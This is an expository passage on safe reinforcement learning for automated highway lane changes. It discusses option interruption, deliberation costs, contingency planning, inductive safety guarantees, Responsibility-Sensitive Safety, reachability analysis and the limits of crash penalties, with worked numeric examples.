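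In June 2025, the UN's World Forum for vehicle regulations voted 37 to 0 to adopt a further condition, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025). It allows regular lane changes only on roads where the system can estimate how fast another vehicle is approaching and can handle that speed. Heavy buses and lorries may change lanes only on roads where a speed limit applies to all types of vehicle in the target lane.

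This resembles an initiation set, but it depends on the road as well as on current traffic. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 36 m/s (about 130 km/h) on a motorway with no speed limit, and a car approaches from behind in the next lane at 50 m/s (180 km/h). With a maximum deceleration of 6 m/s², their stopping distances are 108 and 208 metres, so under the braking criterion, with a 5-metre buffer, the lane change needs a gap of about 105 metres. If the ego vehicle's rear sensors reach only 80 metres, the lane can look empty when it is not safe to enter. If everyone drives at 36 m/s, the stopping distances are equal and the same sensors are sufficient.

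A check such as De Cooman and Suykens's covers only visible cars, so the lane change in the first case would pass. To satisfy the legal condition, a designer could assume that a car is approaching just beyond the sensors' range at the highest speed expected on that road, or exclude such roads from the initiation set.

For driver assistance systems, the law leaves more of the decision to a person. Under UN Regulation No. 171, a system that starts a manoeuvre must be designed to follow national traffic rules, but when the driver starts it, the system only assists. The driver remains responsible in both cases.

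A master policy that chooses lane changes by itself clearly belongs to the first case, manoeuvres started by the system, which is still contentious. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), the World Forum later removed the references to these manoeuvres because they could be misinterpreted and the responsible task force had not yet proposed approving such manoeuvres. The working party took up the subject again in 2026, and according to GlobalAutoRegs, Norway's representative objected that hands-off driving and manoeuvres started by the system might bring driver assistance too close to automated driving.

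## What happens when a manoeuvre is cut short?

A lane change can end early for two reasons. If the safety check fails, the option ends regardless of the agent's value estimates. If the lane change is still safe but another option has become more valuable, the agent may switch to that option, which researchers call interruption. De Cooman and Suykens built the safety stop into their design and left interruption for future work.

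### Switching to a better option

In theory, interruption is a nearly free improvement. Sutton and colleagues proved that an agent never lowers its expected return if it drops option o in state s whenever

v(s) > q(s, o)

Here q(s, o) is the value of continuing with o until it ends, and v(s) is the value of letting the master policy choose again. Both values are defined under the original policy, which always finishes its options.

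To see why this holds, suppose the agent applies the rule to one option and then lets every later option finish. If it reaches a state where switching is better, it gets v(s) instead of the smaller q(s, o), and otherwise nothing changes. So making one option interruptible is at least as good as requiring it to finish. The same argument applies to each later option.

The theorem requires that the environment be a Markov decision process, that the master policy choose based on the current state alone, and that the values be correct wherever the agent relies on them to interrupt. The agent does not have to interrupt at every opportunity.

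Sutton and colleagues tested the rule on a navigation task with seven landmarks, where each option led straight to one landmark. An agent that finished every option needed 600 steps to reach the goal. With interruption, it cut the corners and needed 474. The best possible route took 425. In another task, a sliding mass had to travel from rest at position 0 to rest at position 2, but one option stopped it at position 1. Interruption let the mass skip that stop and arrive in 121 steps instead of more than 200.

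### Repeatedly abandoned lane changes

De Cooman and Suykens tried interruption in some smaller experiments and found that lane changes were frequently aborted. They do not say how often or why, but errors in the value estimates are a likely cause.

Suppose that the true value of finishing a lane change is 6.00 and that of going back is 5.95. An error of 0.1 in the agent's estimate of either value can reverse their order. If each time step independently has a 2% chance of such a reversal, a 50-step lane change has only a 36% chance of being completed. A few steps after the car turns back, the order may reverse again, and the car resumes the lane change. An agent that cannot interrupt a manoeuvre makes this comparison only once, so a small error does little harm.

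Even perfect estimates might not make the driving comfortable, because the theorem covers only what the reward measures. De Cooman and Suykens's reward has no separate penalty for swerving back and forth.

Safety stops can also repeat if the margin fluctuates around the limit, because a lane change could become unavailable at one time step and available again at the next. One remedy would be to require a larger margin for starting than for continuing, such as 10 metres to start and 5 to continue.

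### A charge for switching

To discourage needless interruptions, De Cooman and Suykens propose a deliberation cost, a penalty on the agent for switching. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) developed the idea in *When Waiting is not an Option* for agents that learn their own options. They reasoned that a good option should let the agent choose less often, because choosing an option takes computation and continuing with one takes almost none.

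If the charge is η, the agent should switch only when

v(s) > q(s, o) + η

The charge therefore acts as a margin for error. In the example above, with η at 0.2, the two estimates would have to be wrong by more than 0.25 in total to cause a switch. Long options also spread the charge over more steps. An option that ends after every step is charged η per step, while one with a 98% chance of continuing at each step is charged about 3% of η per step if γ is 0.99.

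Harb and colleagues tested nine versions of the charge on four Atari games. Without a charge, the agents soon learned to end every option after a single step. With one, in the maze-like game *Amidar*, options lasted much longer and ended mainly at intersections, where the agent had a real decision to make. The scores varied widely:

| Game | Score without a charge | Lowest score with a charge | Highest score with a charge |
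|---|---|---|---|
| *Amidar* | 512 | 285 | 880 |
| *Asterix* | 1,950 | 700 | 8,700 |
| *Breakout* | 395 | 182 | 430 |
| *Hero* | 2,625 | 0 | 20,100 |

In every game, some charges helped and others hurt. A designer has to tune the charge to the task, partly because its effect depends on the size of the rewards.

Mirchevska and colleagues used a similar penalty on the highway. Their agent lost 0.01, a value they found by experiment, for choosing a different gap from the previous one, compared with a reward of 1 for a step at the desired speed. Because the agent kept a gap while it was reachable, the penalty mainly influenced which gap it chose next. If De Cooman and Suykens made their options interruptible, their agent could change plan at every time step, and only a penalty would keep it from doing so.

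A fixed penalty for switching options can be too low to prevent needless switches or too high to allow useful ones. In *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026) make the penalty depend on the state. It equals the current option's value minus the best alternative's, or zero if the alternative is at least as good. They tested this in a simulated pinball game by moving the goal after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, their agent succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for an agent with a fixed penalty.

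That penalty works better for a lasting change in the task than for fluctuating estimates. It is close to zero when two options are almost equally good, which is when a small error can reverse a lane change. A driving agent would probably also need a minimum penalty.

There is also a limit to how long an agent should stay committed. *The cost of commitment in option-based hierarchical RL*, a 2026 paper, analyses the trade-off between the overhead of each new choice and the errors of an approximate model, which compound while an option runs.

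These penalties should not delay a safety stop. They cannot do so in De Cooman and Suykens's design, because the agent has no control over safety stops. Penalising the agent for these stops would still lower the estimated value of lane changes that often end early, which might teach it to avoid those lane changes.

### Halfway between two lanes

Suppose the lanes are 3.5 metres wide, the cars are 1.8 metres wide, and the ego vehicle moves left at a steady 0.7 m/s, so that a lane change takes five seconds. A fast car comes up from behind in the left lane, the safety check fails, and the lane change ends. The ego vehicle's options then depend on how far across it is.

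During the first 1.7 metres of sideways movement, a car changing lanes to the left does not overlap sideways with a car in the centre of the left lane. Its position is still safe, so several options may be available. It can go back without a special manoeuvre because the master policy can select a lane change to the right. The nearest lane centre on that side is still that of the original lane, even if the car has already crossed the line.

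However, nothing forces the agent to go back. It could repeatedly select the maintain option and keep straddling the line, although the reward penalises this.

When the ego vehicle is more than 1.7 metres from the centre of its original lane, it is in the other car's path. If the margin is too small, its present position is unsafe and only the emergency option remains. Clipping moves that option's target to the nearest safe position, here the 1.7-metre limit, and the ego vehicle brakes as it moves there. Once it is out of the other car's path, the lane change to the right can become available.

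Returning to the original lane also fails the check if a driver there has moved up into the space the ego vehicle was leaving.

### When is stopping more dangerous than finishing?

In the earlier example, where the driver behind keeps a steady 32 m/s, the safety check stops the lane change after 3.75 seconds. With the dimensions above, the ego vehicle has moved 2.6 metres sideways by then. Finishing the lane change would take another 1.25 seconds, and moving back out of the other car's path would take about 1.3 seconds.

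Those times are almost the same, but the results differ. If the ego vehicle finishes the manoeuvre, it ends up in front of a faster car with no margin left and depends on that driver to slow down. If it goes back, it leaves the other car's path, so going back seems safer as long as the original lane is free.

It matters a great deal whether the ego vehicle brakes on the way. The table compares holding 28 m/s with braking at the full 6 m/s² during those 1.3 seconds:

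| While moving back | Gap to the car behind | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Holds its speed | 20 m | About 0 m |
| Brakes fully | 14 m | −37 m |

Braking increases the distance to a car in front but reduces the distance to a car behind. The emergency option aims for zero speed in either case, so it could make the situation worse when the other car is behind. With hybrid options, the emergency option controls only the lateral position, so the agent could hold its speed while the car moves back laterally.

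In other situations the car should keep going. Suppose the left lane is free, but the car ahead in the original lane brakes hard when the self-driving car is 1.5 metres across. The lane change ends because the two cars still overlap sideways, although moving another 0.3 metres left would clear the car ahead. The emergency option handles this well. The nearest safe position is on the left, so the self-driving car keeps moving left while braking, and the lane change can then resume.

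A stop condition ends a manoeuvre without specifying what the car should do next. It protects the car only if there is a safe way to continue at that moment, and by then it may be too late to start looking for one.

### Preparing the alternative in advance

Contingency planning tries to ensure that the car has a safe alternative before it needs one. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reactive from proactive methods. A reactive planner switches to a fallback after it detects a problem, such as another car cutting in. A proactive planner prepares a plan for each likely development, and all the plans share the same first stretch. The car can drive that stretch before it is clear what the other driver will do, and the planner only has to select a plan where they separate. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses the same structure with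 a learned model that generates several possible futures.

By this definition, De Cooman and Suykens's stop condition is reactive. A proactive version could treat the first 1.7 metres of a lane change as the shared stretch, because within that distance the self-driving car can still turn back without having entered the other car's path. The self-driving car covers that distance in about 2.4 seconds.

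In the example with the steady 32 m/s driver, the margin at that moment is about 10 metres, so the current check lets the lane change continue. With a forecast that included the other car's movement, the ego vehicle could turn back then, more than a second earlier than it does now and before getting in anyone's way.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) applies a strict version of this idea to places where a truck or bus hides other traffic. Its planner controls only speed. It makes an optimistic plan, which assumes no hidden vehicle will appear, and a fallback that is safe even if one does. The car follows the optimistic plan only if a safe fallback will still exist at the next step. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback already prepared. Applied to lane changes, the same rule would end the option while the car could still return to its original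 lane.

The alternative also has to work from wherever the first manoeuvre leaves the car. *Safer Autonomous Driving in a Stochastic, Partially-Observable Environment by Hierarchical Contingency Planning*, a 2022 study, trained a cautious second policy to take over at a simulated intersection. Half of its training episodes began in states that the main policy had visited. In tests with unfamiliar driver behaviour, the main policy succeeded 49.6% of the time. The cautious policy succeeded 95.4% of the time, compared with 88.5% when it had trained only from the normal starting point.

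A highway agent could benefit from similar practice. If safety stops are rare in training, it gets little experience of choosing what to do when it is between two lanes. Starting some episodes halfway through a lane change would be an easy way to give it more.

Sometimes the best alternative is to wait for clearer information, but waiting needs a safety check too. *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (Manas and Paschke, 2026) describes a planner that can postpone a decision for 0.1 seconds when, for example, two predictions of another driver's behaviour are almost equally likely. It first simulates a set of simple steering and acceleration commands for up to 1.5 seconds against every predicted behaviour, and postpones only if at least one of these commands keeps the minimum distance throughout.

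The planner postponed on 10.5% of time steps and had no collisions in 300 simulated episodes. Manas and Paschke give no formal guarantee for the postponed steps. The planner also looks ahead for much less time than a five-second lane change takes, so it could approve a wait that leaves the car badly placed later.

### Starting again after a standstill

If only the emergency option remains, the car eventually stops, possibly across a lane line. With single or combined options, it must then speed up twice to reach the minimum lane-change speed before it can move to a lane centre.

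Regulators require an automated vehicle that can no longer cope to bring itself to a stop, which they call a minimal risk condition. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, stress that this is the least risky state in the circumstances, not necessarily a safe one. Under EU rules, a fully automated vehicle may leave this state only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Kröger and Brettin found no detailed rules for how the vehicle should then rejoin traffic.

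De Cooman and Suykens's emergency option has no such requirement. Another option can take over at the next time step if it passes the safety check, which looks only at positions and speeds. That makes sense after brief hard braking, but if the car stopped because of a faulty sensor, the check could pass because the sensor does not detect an approaching car. To meet the EU condition, a designer could add the required confirmation to the initiation set of every option that moves a stopped car.

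## What exactly is guaranteed, and on which assumptions?

De Cooman and Suykens write that their design maintains "strong safety guarantees" at every time step, even though the agent chooses among longer manoeuvres, but they do not state a theorem. The strongest version of the guarantee would be that if the car starts in a safe state, and every action keeps it in one as long as other drivers stay within certain limits, then no sequence of options leads to a collision. This follows by a short induction. Showing that the car meets the conditions is harder, especially when it moves in front of another vehicle.

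### The inductive argument

*Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) notes that avoiding collisions over a short planning horizon does not ensure safety afterwards. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s and a stationary lorry is 65 metres ahead. The car will not hit the lorry in the next two seconds, but it needs 75 metres to stop when braking at 6 m/s², so only steering can still prevent a collision.

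The argument therefore needs a set of states in which the car can stay indefinitely. A set is control-invariant if, from every state in it, some action always keeps the car inside. Let f(s, a, w) be the state that follows s when the ego vehicle takes action a and the other drivers do w, and let W be all the behaviour that the designer assumes is possible. The argument works for a set C if:

- no state in C is a collision;
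- for every state s in C, there is an action a such that f(s, a, w) is in C for every w in W.

Suppose the car starts in C, and the program permits only actions that meet the second condition. Whenever the car is in C, at least one permitted action exists, and every permitted action keeps the car in C at the next time step. By induction, the car is in C at every time step and never collides.

This argument does not depend on options or learning. The guarantee is the same for a master policy that chooses at random as for a trained one, so it can also hold during training.

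In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction* (2020), Krasowski, Wang and Althoff found that safety can depend entirely on the checks. They trained lane-changing agents with a safety layer that removed unsafe actions, and the agents caused no collisions. When the researchers switched the layer off, the same agents collided in 23% to 27% of test scenarios. Because the layer had prevented dangerous situations, the agents had never learned to handle them.

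### What the fallback option has to do

The second condition requires a suitable action in every state of C, including states where every ordinary option fails the safety check. The fallback option must provide that action, so it must be available everywhere and its action must keep the car in C.

Emergency braking does this for a car ahead in the same lane. Under the braking criterion, the margin is Δx + v_L²/2b − v_F²/2b. If a_L and a_F are the accelerations of the leading and following cars, with negative values for braking, the margin changes at a rate of

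v_L · (1 + a_L/b) − v_F · (1 + a_F/b)

metres per second. When the ego vehicle is the following car and brakes fully, a_F equals −b and the second term is zero. The first term is negative only if the leading car brakes harder than b. So while the ego vehicle brakes fully, the margin cannot shrink, whatever the driver ahead does within that limit.

The criterion also requires the present gap to exceed Δx_safe. This condition follows too, because the gap shrinks only while the ego vehicle is faster, and during that time the gap is larger than the margin.

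Full braking reduces the margin to a car behind, as in the earlier case of the abandoned lane change. The ego vehicle is then the leading car, so the first term is zero. If the driver behind holds 32 m/s, the margin shrinks by 32 metres per second. Accelerating from 28 m/s at 2 m/s² would instead increase it by about 5 metres per second, but the emergency option is always an attempt to slow down.

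If the assumptions hold, the ego vehicle is guaranteed not to run into a car ahead of it in its path. It is safe from a car behind only if that car's driver brakes hard enough and soon enough. A driver who is looking at a phone may brake too late and hit the ego vehicle even if it follows every rule.

### Which parts of the design provide the guarantee?

Most of the guarantee comes from repeating the check at every time step. An option may run for five seconds, but each check has to justify only the next action, because another check follows.

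The start condition plays a small part in the safety guarantee by restricting an option's first action, which the stop condition cannot prevent because it applies to the state the car reaches after an action. Beyond that, the start condition mainly keeps the car from committing to manoeuvres it would soon abandon.

Krasowski and colleagues relied far more on the start condition because their agent could not abort a lane change. The check at the start had to cover the whole manoeuvre, including every movement that the surrounding vehicles might make within the assumed limits. De Cooman and Suykens can use a much simpler prediction because they check again a moment later.

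With single options, the start and stop conditions would be enough for cars ahead without clipping if every option's command stayed between the car's present values and its targets, because a passing check already covers that range. The emergency option would still work for cars ahead because its target speed is zero, which is always below the upper limit. But without clipping, it would hold its lateral position even if that position were in another car's path.

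The hybrid design needs action bounds. Its agent chooses the speed directly, so no start or stop condition applies to speed. Without the bounds, the agent could accelerate into the car ahead even while its lateral option was working correctly.

De Cooman and colleagues point out that rescaling with a fixed middle value also requires that value to lie within the bounds in every state. "No change in speed" would not qualify, because the car sometimes has to slow down.

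### When the assumptions fail

The following examples again use a maximum deceleration b of 6 m/s² and a Δx_safe of 5 metres.

The braking criterion assumes that both cars can brake equally hard. Two cars travelling at 30 m/s, 6 metres apart, satisfy it. But if the leading car brakes at 8 m/s² and the ego vehicle can brake at only 6 m/s², they collide after about 2.4 seconds, with the ego vehicle still moving almost 5 m/s faster than the leading car.

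The value of b also has to be right. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 28 m/s, 20 metres behind a car travelling at 25 m/s. The program calculates a margin of 6.75 metres and allows the ego vehicle to hold its speed. On a slippery road where both cars can brake at only 3 m/s², the true margin is −6.5 metres, so the cars collide if both brake at that rate.

De Cooman and colleagues assume that a following car reacts instantly. They describe Δx_safe as a minimum distance between the cars, not as an allowance for delay. At 30 m/s, every second of delay adds 30 metres to the stopping distance, so a buffer of 5 metres covers only about a sixth of a second. If the ego vehicle in the first example responds one second late, it hits the leading car half a second after starting to brake, even if both cars brake equally hard.

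*Limited Visibility and Uncertainty Aware Motion Planning for Automated Driving* (2018) requires a fallback manoeuvre to exist for at least twice the planner's delay. The designer also has to account for delays in perception and in the brakes and steering. Even without the perception delay, a delay of 0.1 seconds in planning and 0.2 seconds in the brakes and steering would require 0.4 seconds (2 × 0.1 + 0.2), or 12 metres at 30 m/s.

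**Discrete time steps.** The calculation for emergency braking assumes that the car can start braking at any instant, but the program decides only once per time step. If the leading car brakes fully just after a decision, an ego vehicle travelling at 30 m/s loses 3 metres of margin over a 0.1-second step if it holds its speed, and 4 metres if it is accelerating at 2 m/s². A 5-metre buffer covers one such step but leaves little for any other delay.

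Checks at fixed times can also miss a collision that happens between two checks. Labzhaniia and colleagues avoid this for traffic moving in the same direction by testing critical moments, such as when two vehicles are closest, instead of evenly spaced ones. At highway speeds and time steps of 0.1 seconds, the lost margin is probably a larger problem than missed collisions.

The safety check predicts a change in the ego vehicle but leaves all other cars unchanged. This does little harm for cars ahead in the same lane, because the braking criterion already allows for them braking suddenly. The criterion does not allow for sudden lane changes.

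Suppose the ego vehicle is doing 28 m/s when a car doing 25 m/s cuts in 10 metres ahead. The other car did not count towards the ego vehicle's speed limit while it was in the next lane. Once the two overlap laterally, the margin is −3.25 metres, so the ego vehicle is outside the safe set without having taken an unsafe action. If the ego vehicle brakes fully and the other driver keeps a steady speed, the margin rises above 5 metres again in about a third of a second. If the other driver brakes fully at once, the cars collide.

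The guarantee assumes **perfect sensing**. De Cooman and colleagues count a vehicle as visible if it is part of the agent's state, and the program treats any other vehicle as absent. If the ego vehicle is following a lorry at 30 m/s and the lorry swerves to reveal a stationary car 60 metres ahead, the ego vehicle hits that car at about 13 m/s, even with immediate full braking.

Small measurement errors matter too. If a car ahead is travelling at 30 m/s and the program overestimates its speed by 1 m/s, it overestimates the margin by about 5 metres, which uses up the whole buffer.

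When two options run together, each is checked separately, so the combination can be unsafe even if each option is safe on its own. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 28 m/s with its lane empty ahead, and a car 15 metres ahead in the left lane is travelling at 27 m/s. Moving left at 28 m/s leaves a margin of 10.4 metres and passes the check. Speeding up to 30 m/s in the current lane also passes. But doing both would put the vehicle in the left lane at 30 m/s, with a margin of only 0.75 metres.

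The repeated check catches this case. If the ego vehicle accelerates at 2 m/s² while the other car holds its speed, the lane change fails the check after half a second, well before the cars overlap sideways. The remaining risk comes from speed and position changing together within one time step.

This weakness comes from the action bounds, which limit speed based only on the car's present position, so the continuous agent has it too. A stricter design would choose the lateral movement first and then calculate a speed limit for every position the car could occupy during the next time step.

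### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the Mobileye model by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, makes several of these assumptions explicit. Its minimum following distance is

d_min = max( 0, v_F·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_F + a·ρ)²/2b_F − v_L²/2b_L )

ρ is the response time of the following car, and a is the highest acceleration it may use during that time. It must then brake at b_F or harder. The leading car may brake at up to b_L. The first two terms give the distance the following car covers before braking, the third is the distance it covers while braking, and the last is the leading car's stopping distance.

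For two cars at 30 m/s, let ρ be 0.5 seconds, a 2 m/s², b_F 6 m/s² and b_L 8 m/s². The minimum distance is then

15 + 0.25 + 80.1 − 56.3 = 39.1 metres

The braking criterion would accept any gap above 5 metres.

The proof of safety is also an induction, but over periods of danger instead of time steps. Each period begins when the gap falls below d_min and ends when the gap is safe again or the following car has stopped. Because d_min includes the response time, a car that brakes as required cannot hit the car ahead during that period. The same reasoning applies to each later period. The proof does not apply if the leading car brakes harder than b_L.

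*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion, to prove that no collisions occur under the model's rules on speed and following distance. It then translated the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. This gives strong assurance about the logic, but the proof assumes a limit on how hard the driver ahead brakes, and a theorem prover can't show that a real driver will stay within it.

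RSS does not guarantee that a car will never be in a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that such a guarantee is impossible unless the car stays parked, because a car surrounded by others on a highway cannot escape if one of them drives into it.

The goal is that the car never *causes* an accident. It must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must take care where visibility is limited, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. If everyone follows these rules and the assumptions hold, no accidents happen.

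This division of responsibility suits the braking criterion, because after a lane change the driver behind has to brake if the gap becomes too small. But the rule protects the passengers only if that driver does brake. The model also covers only decisions and assumes that the hardware and software work correctly.

### Covering every behaviour within stated limits

Reachability analysis calculates every place that each surrounding vehicle could occupy at each moment, given limits such as its maximum acceleration, rather than predicting a single future. It allows a manoeuvre only if the self-driving car avoids all of those places at the corresponding times.

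Krasowski and colleagues used this method for each possible lane change, with a planning horizon of 2.7 seconds. The predictions accounted for vehicles' physical limits and traffic rules, such as a ban on driving backwards on a highway. The program added full braking to the end of each planned path to check whether the car would finish in an invariably safe state, from which it can remain safe indefinitely. The car never carried out this extra braking. If no path passed, an adaptive cruise controller that had been proven safe took over.

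That last check lets a short prediction support a permanent guarantee. Pek and Althoff introduced invariably safe sets in 2018 in *Efficient Computation of Invariably Safe States for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, along with a conservative way to calculate them in a time that grows linearly with the number of other road users. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, a later study by Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff, extends this kind of check to intersections. Wang and Althoff's safe reinforcement learning method also combines the agent's intended trajectory with a fail-safe trajectory and an invariably safe set.

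The ideal is the maximal safe set, which contains every state from which the car can stay safe. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes how to find it by extending the time horizon until the calculated values stop changing. This gives the true set only if the assumed movements, control limits and disturbances match those of the problem. The exact calculation is also intractable for most traffic situations, so the 2021 work on hidden traffic uses a finite horizon that ends in a known safe set, as Krasowski and colleagues do.

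Set-based methods can include road users that the sensors have not detected. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) predicts all acceptable behaviour of both detected and potentially hidden road users. This would address the example of the stationary car behind the lorry. But "acceptable" partly means obeying the traffic rules, so a driver who breaks one can still fall outside the prediction.

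Set-based methods therefore also depend on assumptions, but these take the form of limits that engineers can test. Krasowski and colleagues warn that if the assumed physical limits are too low, the predicted set does not cover what vehicles really do, and the car may act unsafely. They suggest comparing the predicted sets with recorded behaviour.

### The price of caution

Wider limits make the guarantee more reliable but leave the car with fewer options. The table applies the RSS formula to cars travelling at 30 m/s. Each row adds to the assumptions in the row above. To merge between two cars, a 5-metre-long ego vehicle needs the minimum distance both in front and behind.

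| Assumption | Minimum distance | Gap needed to merge |
|---|---|---|
| Instant response, both cars brake at 6 m/s² | 0 m | 5 m |
| The following car responds after 0.5 seconds | 15 m | 35 m |
| It accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time | 20 m | 46 m |
| The leading car may brake at 8 m/s² | 39 m | 83 m |
| The leading car may stop instantly | 95 m | 196 m |

If drivers leave two seconds between cars, each gap is 60 metres long, and the ego vehicle can merge under the first three sets of assumptions but not under the last two. A car staying in its lane 35 metres behind another may hold its speed under the third set, but under the fourth that gap is already unsafe, so only the emergency option remains.

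Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say the last row amounts to assuming that every car ahead is standing still, which would prevent normal traffic. They also reject a rule that a car may change lanes only if nobody else has to adjust, because in most societies a car following it would block traffic. They want regulators to choose reasonable limits, which could differ between human and automated drivers and between wet and dry roads.

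Krasowski and colleagues measured this cost using 5.1 hours of recorded traffic on German highways. The agent took the place of a recorded vehicle and had to reach that vehicle's final position. They tested two kinds of neural network, a plain one and one with a memory (LSTM):

| Agent | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM without safety layer | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| Plain network without safety layer | 0.8% | 97.1% |
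| LSTM with safety layer | 0% | 87.5% |
| Plain network with safety layer | 0% | 75.4% |

When the experimenters added the layer for the test, the agents trained without it reached the goal in 87% of scenarios, again without causing collisions. The layer itself therefore lowered their success rate by about 8 to 10 percentage points. The plain network's further drop to 75.4% must have come from training with the layer. Average speeds were almost the same for all the agents and the original human drivers, so the caution mainly resulted in missed goals. Krasowski and colleagues found this caution strongest in dense traffic, where the predicted sets left little free space.

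The recorded cars could not react to the ego vehicle, and the experimenters counted only collisions that the ego vehicle caused, of which there were none. Real drivers might have made room for it, so the test may overstate how much caution reduces performance.

The layer also increased the computing time for each training step from 0.112 to 5.46 seconds. Agents with the layer needed only a third as many steps, but their training still took about 16 times as long.

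A planner can be less cautious if it adjusts its limits to the drivers nearby. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a planner that learns sets of likely control inputs for human drivers while the car is on the road. The paper proves by induction that if a safe plan exists now, one will still exist at the next update, provided that the drivers stay within the learned sets. For routine driving, it also assumes that nobody behaves very irrationally or deliberately causes danger beyond the planning horizon. A calm driver leaves the car with more options, but the proof no longer applies if that driver suddenly acts outside the learned set.

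## How does this compare with other ways of making reinforcement learning safe?

Crash penalties and limits on average safety violations only discourage dangerous actions, so the agent has to encounter danger before it learns to avoid it. Shields, safety layers, and start and stop conditions block dangerous actions from the first step of training, but they require the designer to supply a test for danger and a good enough model of traffic.

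### Penalties for crashes

The simplest method subtracts a large number from the reward whenever the car crashes. It requires no model of traffic, and the designer only has to pick the number. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, argue that no number works well when crashes are rare.

Their example is learning to overtake. An attempt without a crash earns a reward between −1 and 1, and a crash, which has probability p, earns −r. Crashes therefore lower the average reward by about pr. If pr is small, a reckless policy can outscore a careful one. Suppose each completed overtake earns one point, and the careful policy completes 80% of its overtakes while the reckless one completes 90%. The reckless policy gains 0.1 points per attempt, and if it crashes once in a million attempts, only a penalty above 100,000 outweighs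 that gain. To outweigh any gain, r has to be well above 1/p, which is a million in this example.

Such a large penalty makes the reward erratic. Its variance, which measures how widely it scatters around its average, equals the average of its square minus the square of its average. Crashes alone contribute pr² to the average square, and the average reward can be no further from zero than pr + 1 − p. So

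variance ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)²

If p is one in a million and r is a million, the first term is a million and the second is about 4. Without crashes, the variance could be at most 1.

Estimating an average to within about 0.1 takes roughly 100 attempts when the variance is 1, and 100 million when the variance is a million. At 25 seconds per attempt, the length of the merging task in the same paper, 100 million attempts would take about 79 years of simulated driving to score one policy. Training also requires working out how to improve the policy, which is harder still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want p to be as low as one in a billion, which would multiply both the 100 million attempts and the 79 years by a thousand.

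A common way to reduce variance is to subtract a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from each result. This helps little here because the baseline has to come from the same rare crashes. Any method that learns about crashes only from experience also needs a million attempts, on average, to produce one.

The argument is weaker if the designer also penalises near misses, which are far more common than crashes, as De Cooman and Suykens do with their penalty for close following. But the agent can still accept a near miss in exchange for other rewards, and safety then depends on how well the penalised events represent real danger. The highway agents that De Cooman and colleagues trained with penalties but no action bounds still crashed occasionally after long training.

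### Learned desires under fixed constraints

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' remedy is to take safety out of the learned part altogether. The agent learns to output "desires", and a fixed planner turns them into a path. The desires consist of:

- a target speed;
- a lateral position in steps of half a lane, so the car can aim for the line between two lanes;
- a label for every nearby car, which tells the planner to give way to it, go ahead of it or keep clear of it.

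The planner looks for the path that best matches these desires. If the label is "give way", for example, it penalises a path unless the self-driving car reaches the crossing point at least half a second after the other car. Hard constraints rule out any path that leaves the road or comes close to where another car is predicted to be at about that time. A badly trained agent can therefore make the car hesitate or annoy other drivers, but the planner will not choose a path that is predicted to lead to a collision.

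In the paper's experiments, each path covers only one second, so the car can still end up where no safe path remains. The paper describes the constraints as guaranteeing safety but does not prove that a safe path will always exist. A year later, the same researchers published RSS, which supplies a rule meant to keep a safe path available.

With eight nearby cars, the agent would have to choose among almost 46,000 combinations of position and labels, not counting speed. An **option graph** splits this choice into a series of small decisions. The agent first decides whether it is preparing to merge or already merging, then whether to change lanes. If it decides to change, it can go, push in by aiming for the line, or stay where it is for now. It then chooses whether to speed up, slow down or hold its speed, and labels the other cars one at a time.

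The graph also reduces variance, which grows with the number of decisions in an attempt. A merge takes about 25 seconds, or 250 decisions at ten per second. With the graph, the agent can learn to label cars from stretches of two or three seconds, or 20 to 30 decisions. It can choose lanes once a second, which makes 25 decisions in the whole attempt.

They tried the system on a double merge, where cars enter a shared stretch of road from both sides and some must cross to the other side before it ends. The networks first learned to imitate human drivers, then trained in a simulator with two groups of cars. The groups took turns learning for ten rounds, with the other group's policy held fixed. The training method uses the total reward of each attempt, so it does not require the Markov assumption, which other drivers may violate.

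Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this test a demonstration. They used proprietary software and reported no success rates, collision rates or comparisons with other methods. The case for their design therefore rests much more on the variance argument, which is sound for crash penalties, than on the test.

De Cooman and Suykens also enforce safety outside the learner, but they do so before the agent chooses, using a start condition that removes an unsafe lane change from its options. In the 2016 design, by contrast, the agent can choose "go" while the planner keeps the car in its lane, so a log of the agent's desires may not match what the car did.

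Manas and Paschke's 2026 planner makes the same division between hard limits and preferences, though it involves no learning. The hard limits require a distance of at least 1.5 metres from other vehicles and a speed below 25 m/s, while the preferences are for 6 metres and below 20 m/s. If the planner cannot find a solution in time, it drops the preferences and keeps the hard limits. When Manas and Paschke tested the two separately, the hard limits provided the safety and the preferences improved clearance and smoothness.

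### Limits on average cost

Constrained optimisation gives danger its own score, called a cost, and limits the average:

maximise E[return] subject to E[cost] ≤ d

A Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ. The agent maximises

E[return] − λ · ( E[cost] − d )

and the program raises λ while the average cost is above d and lowers it otherwise. The designer has to choose an acceptable cost but does not have to guess the size of the penalty.

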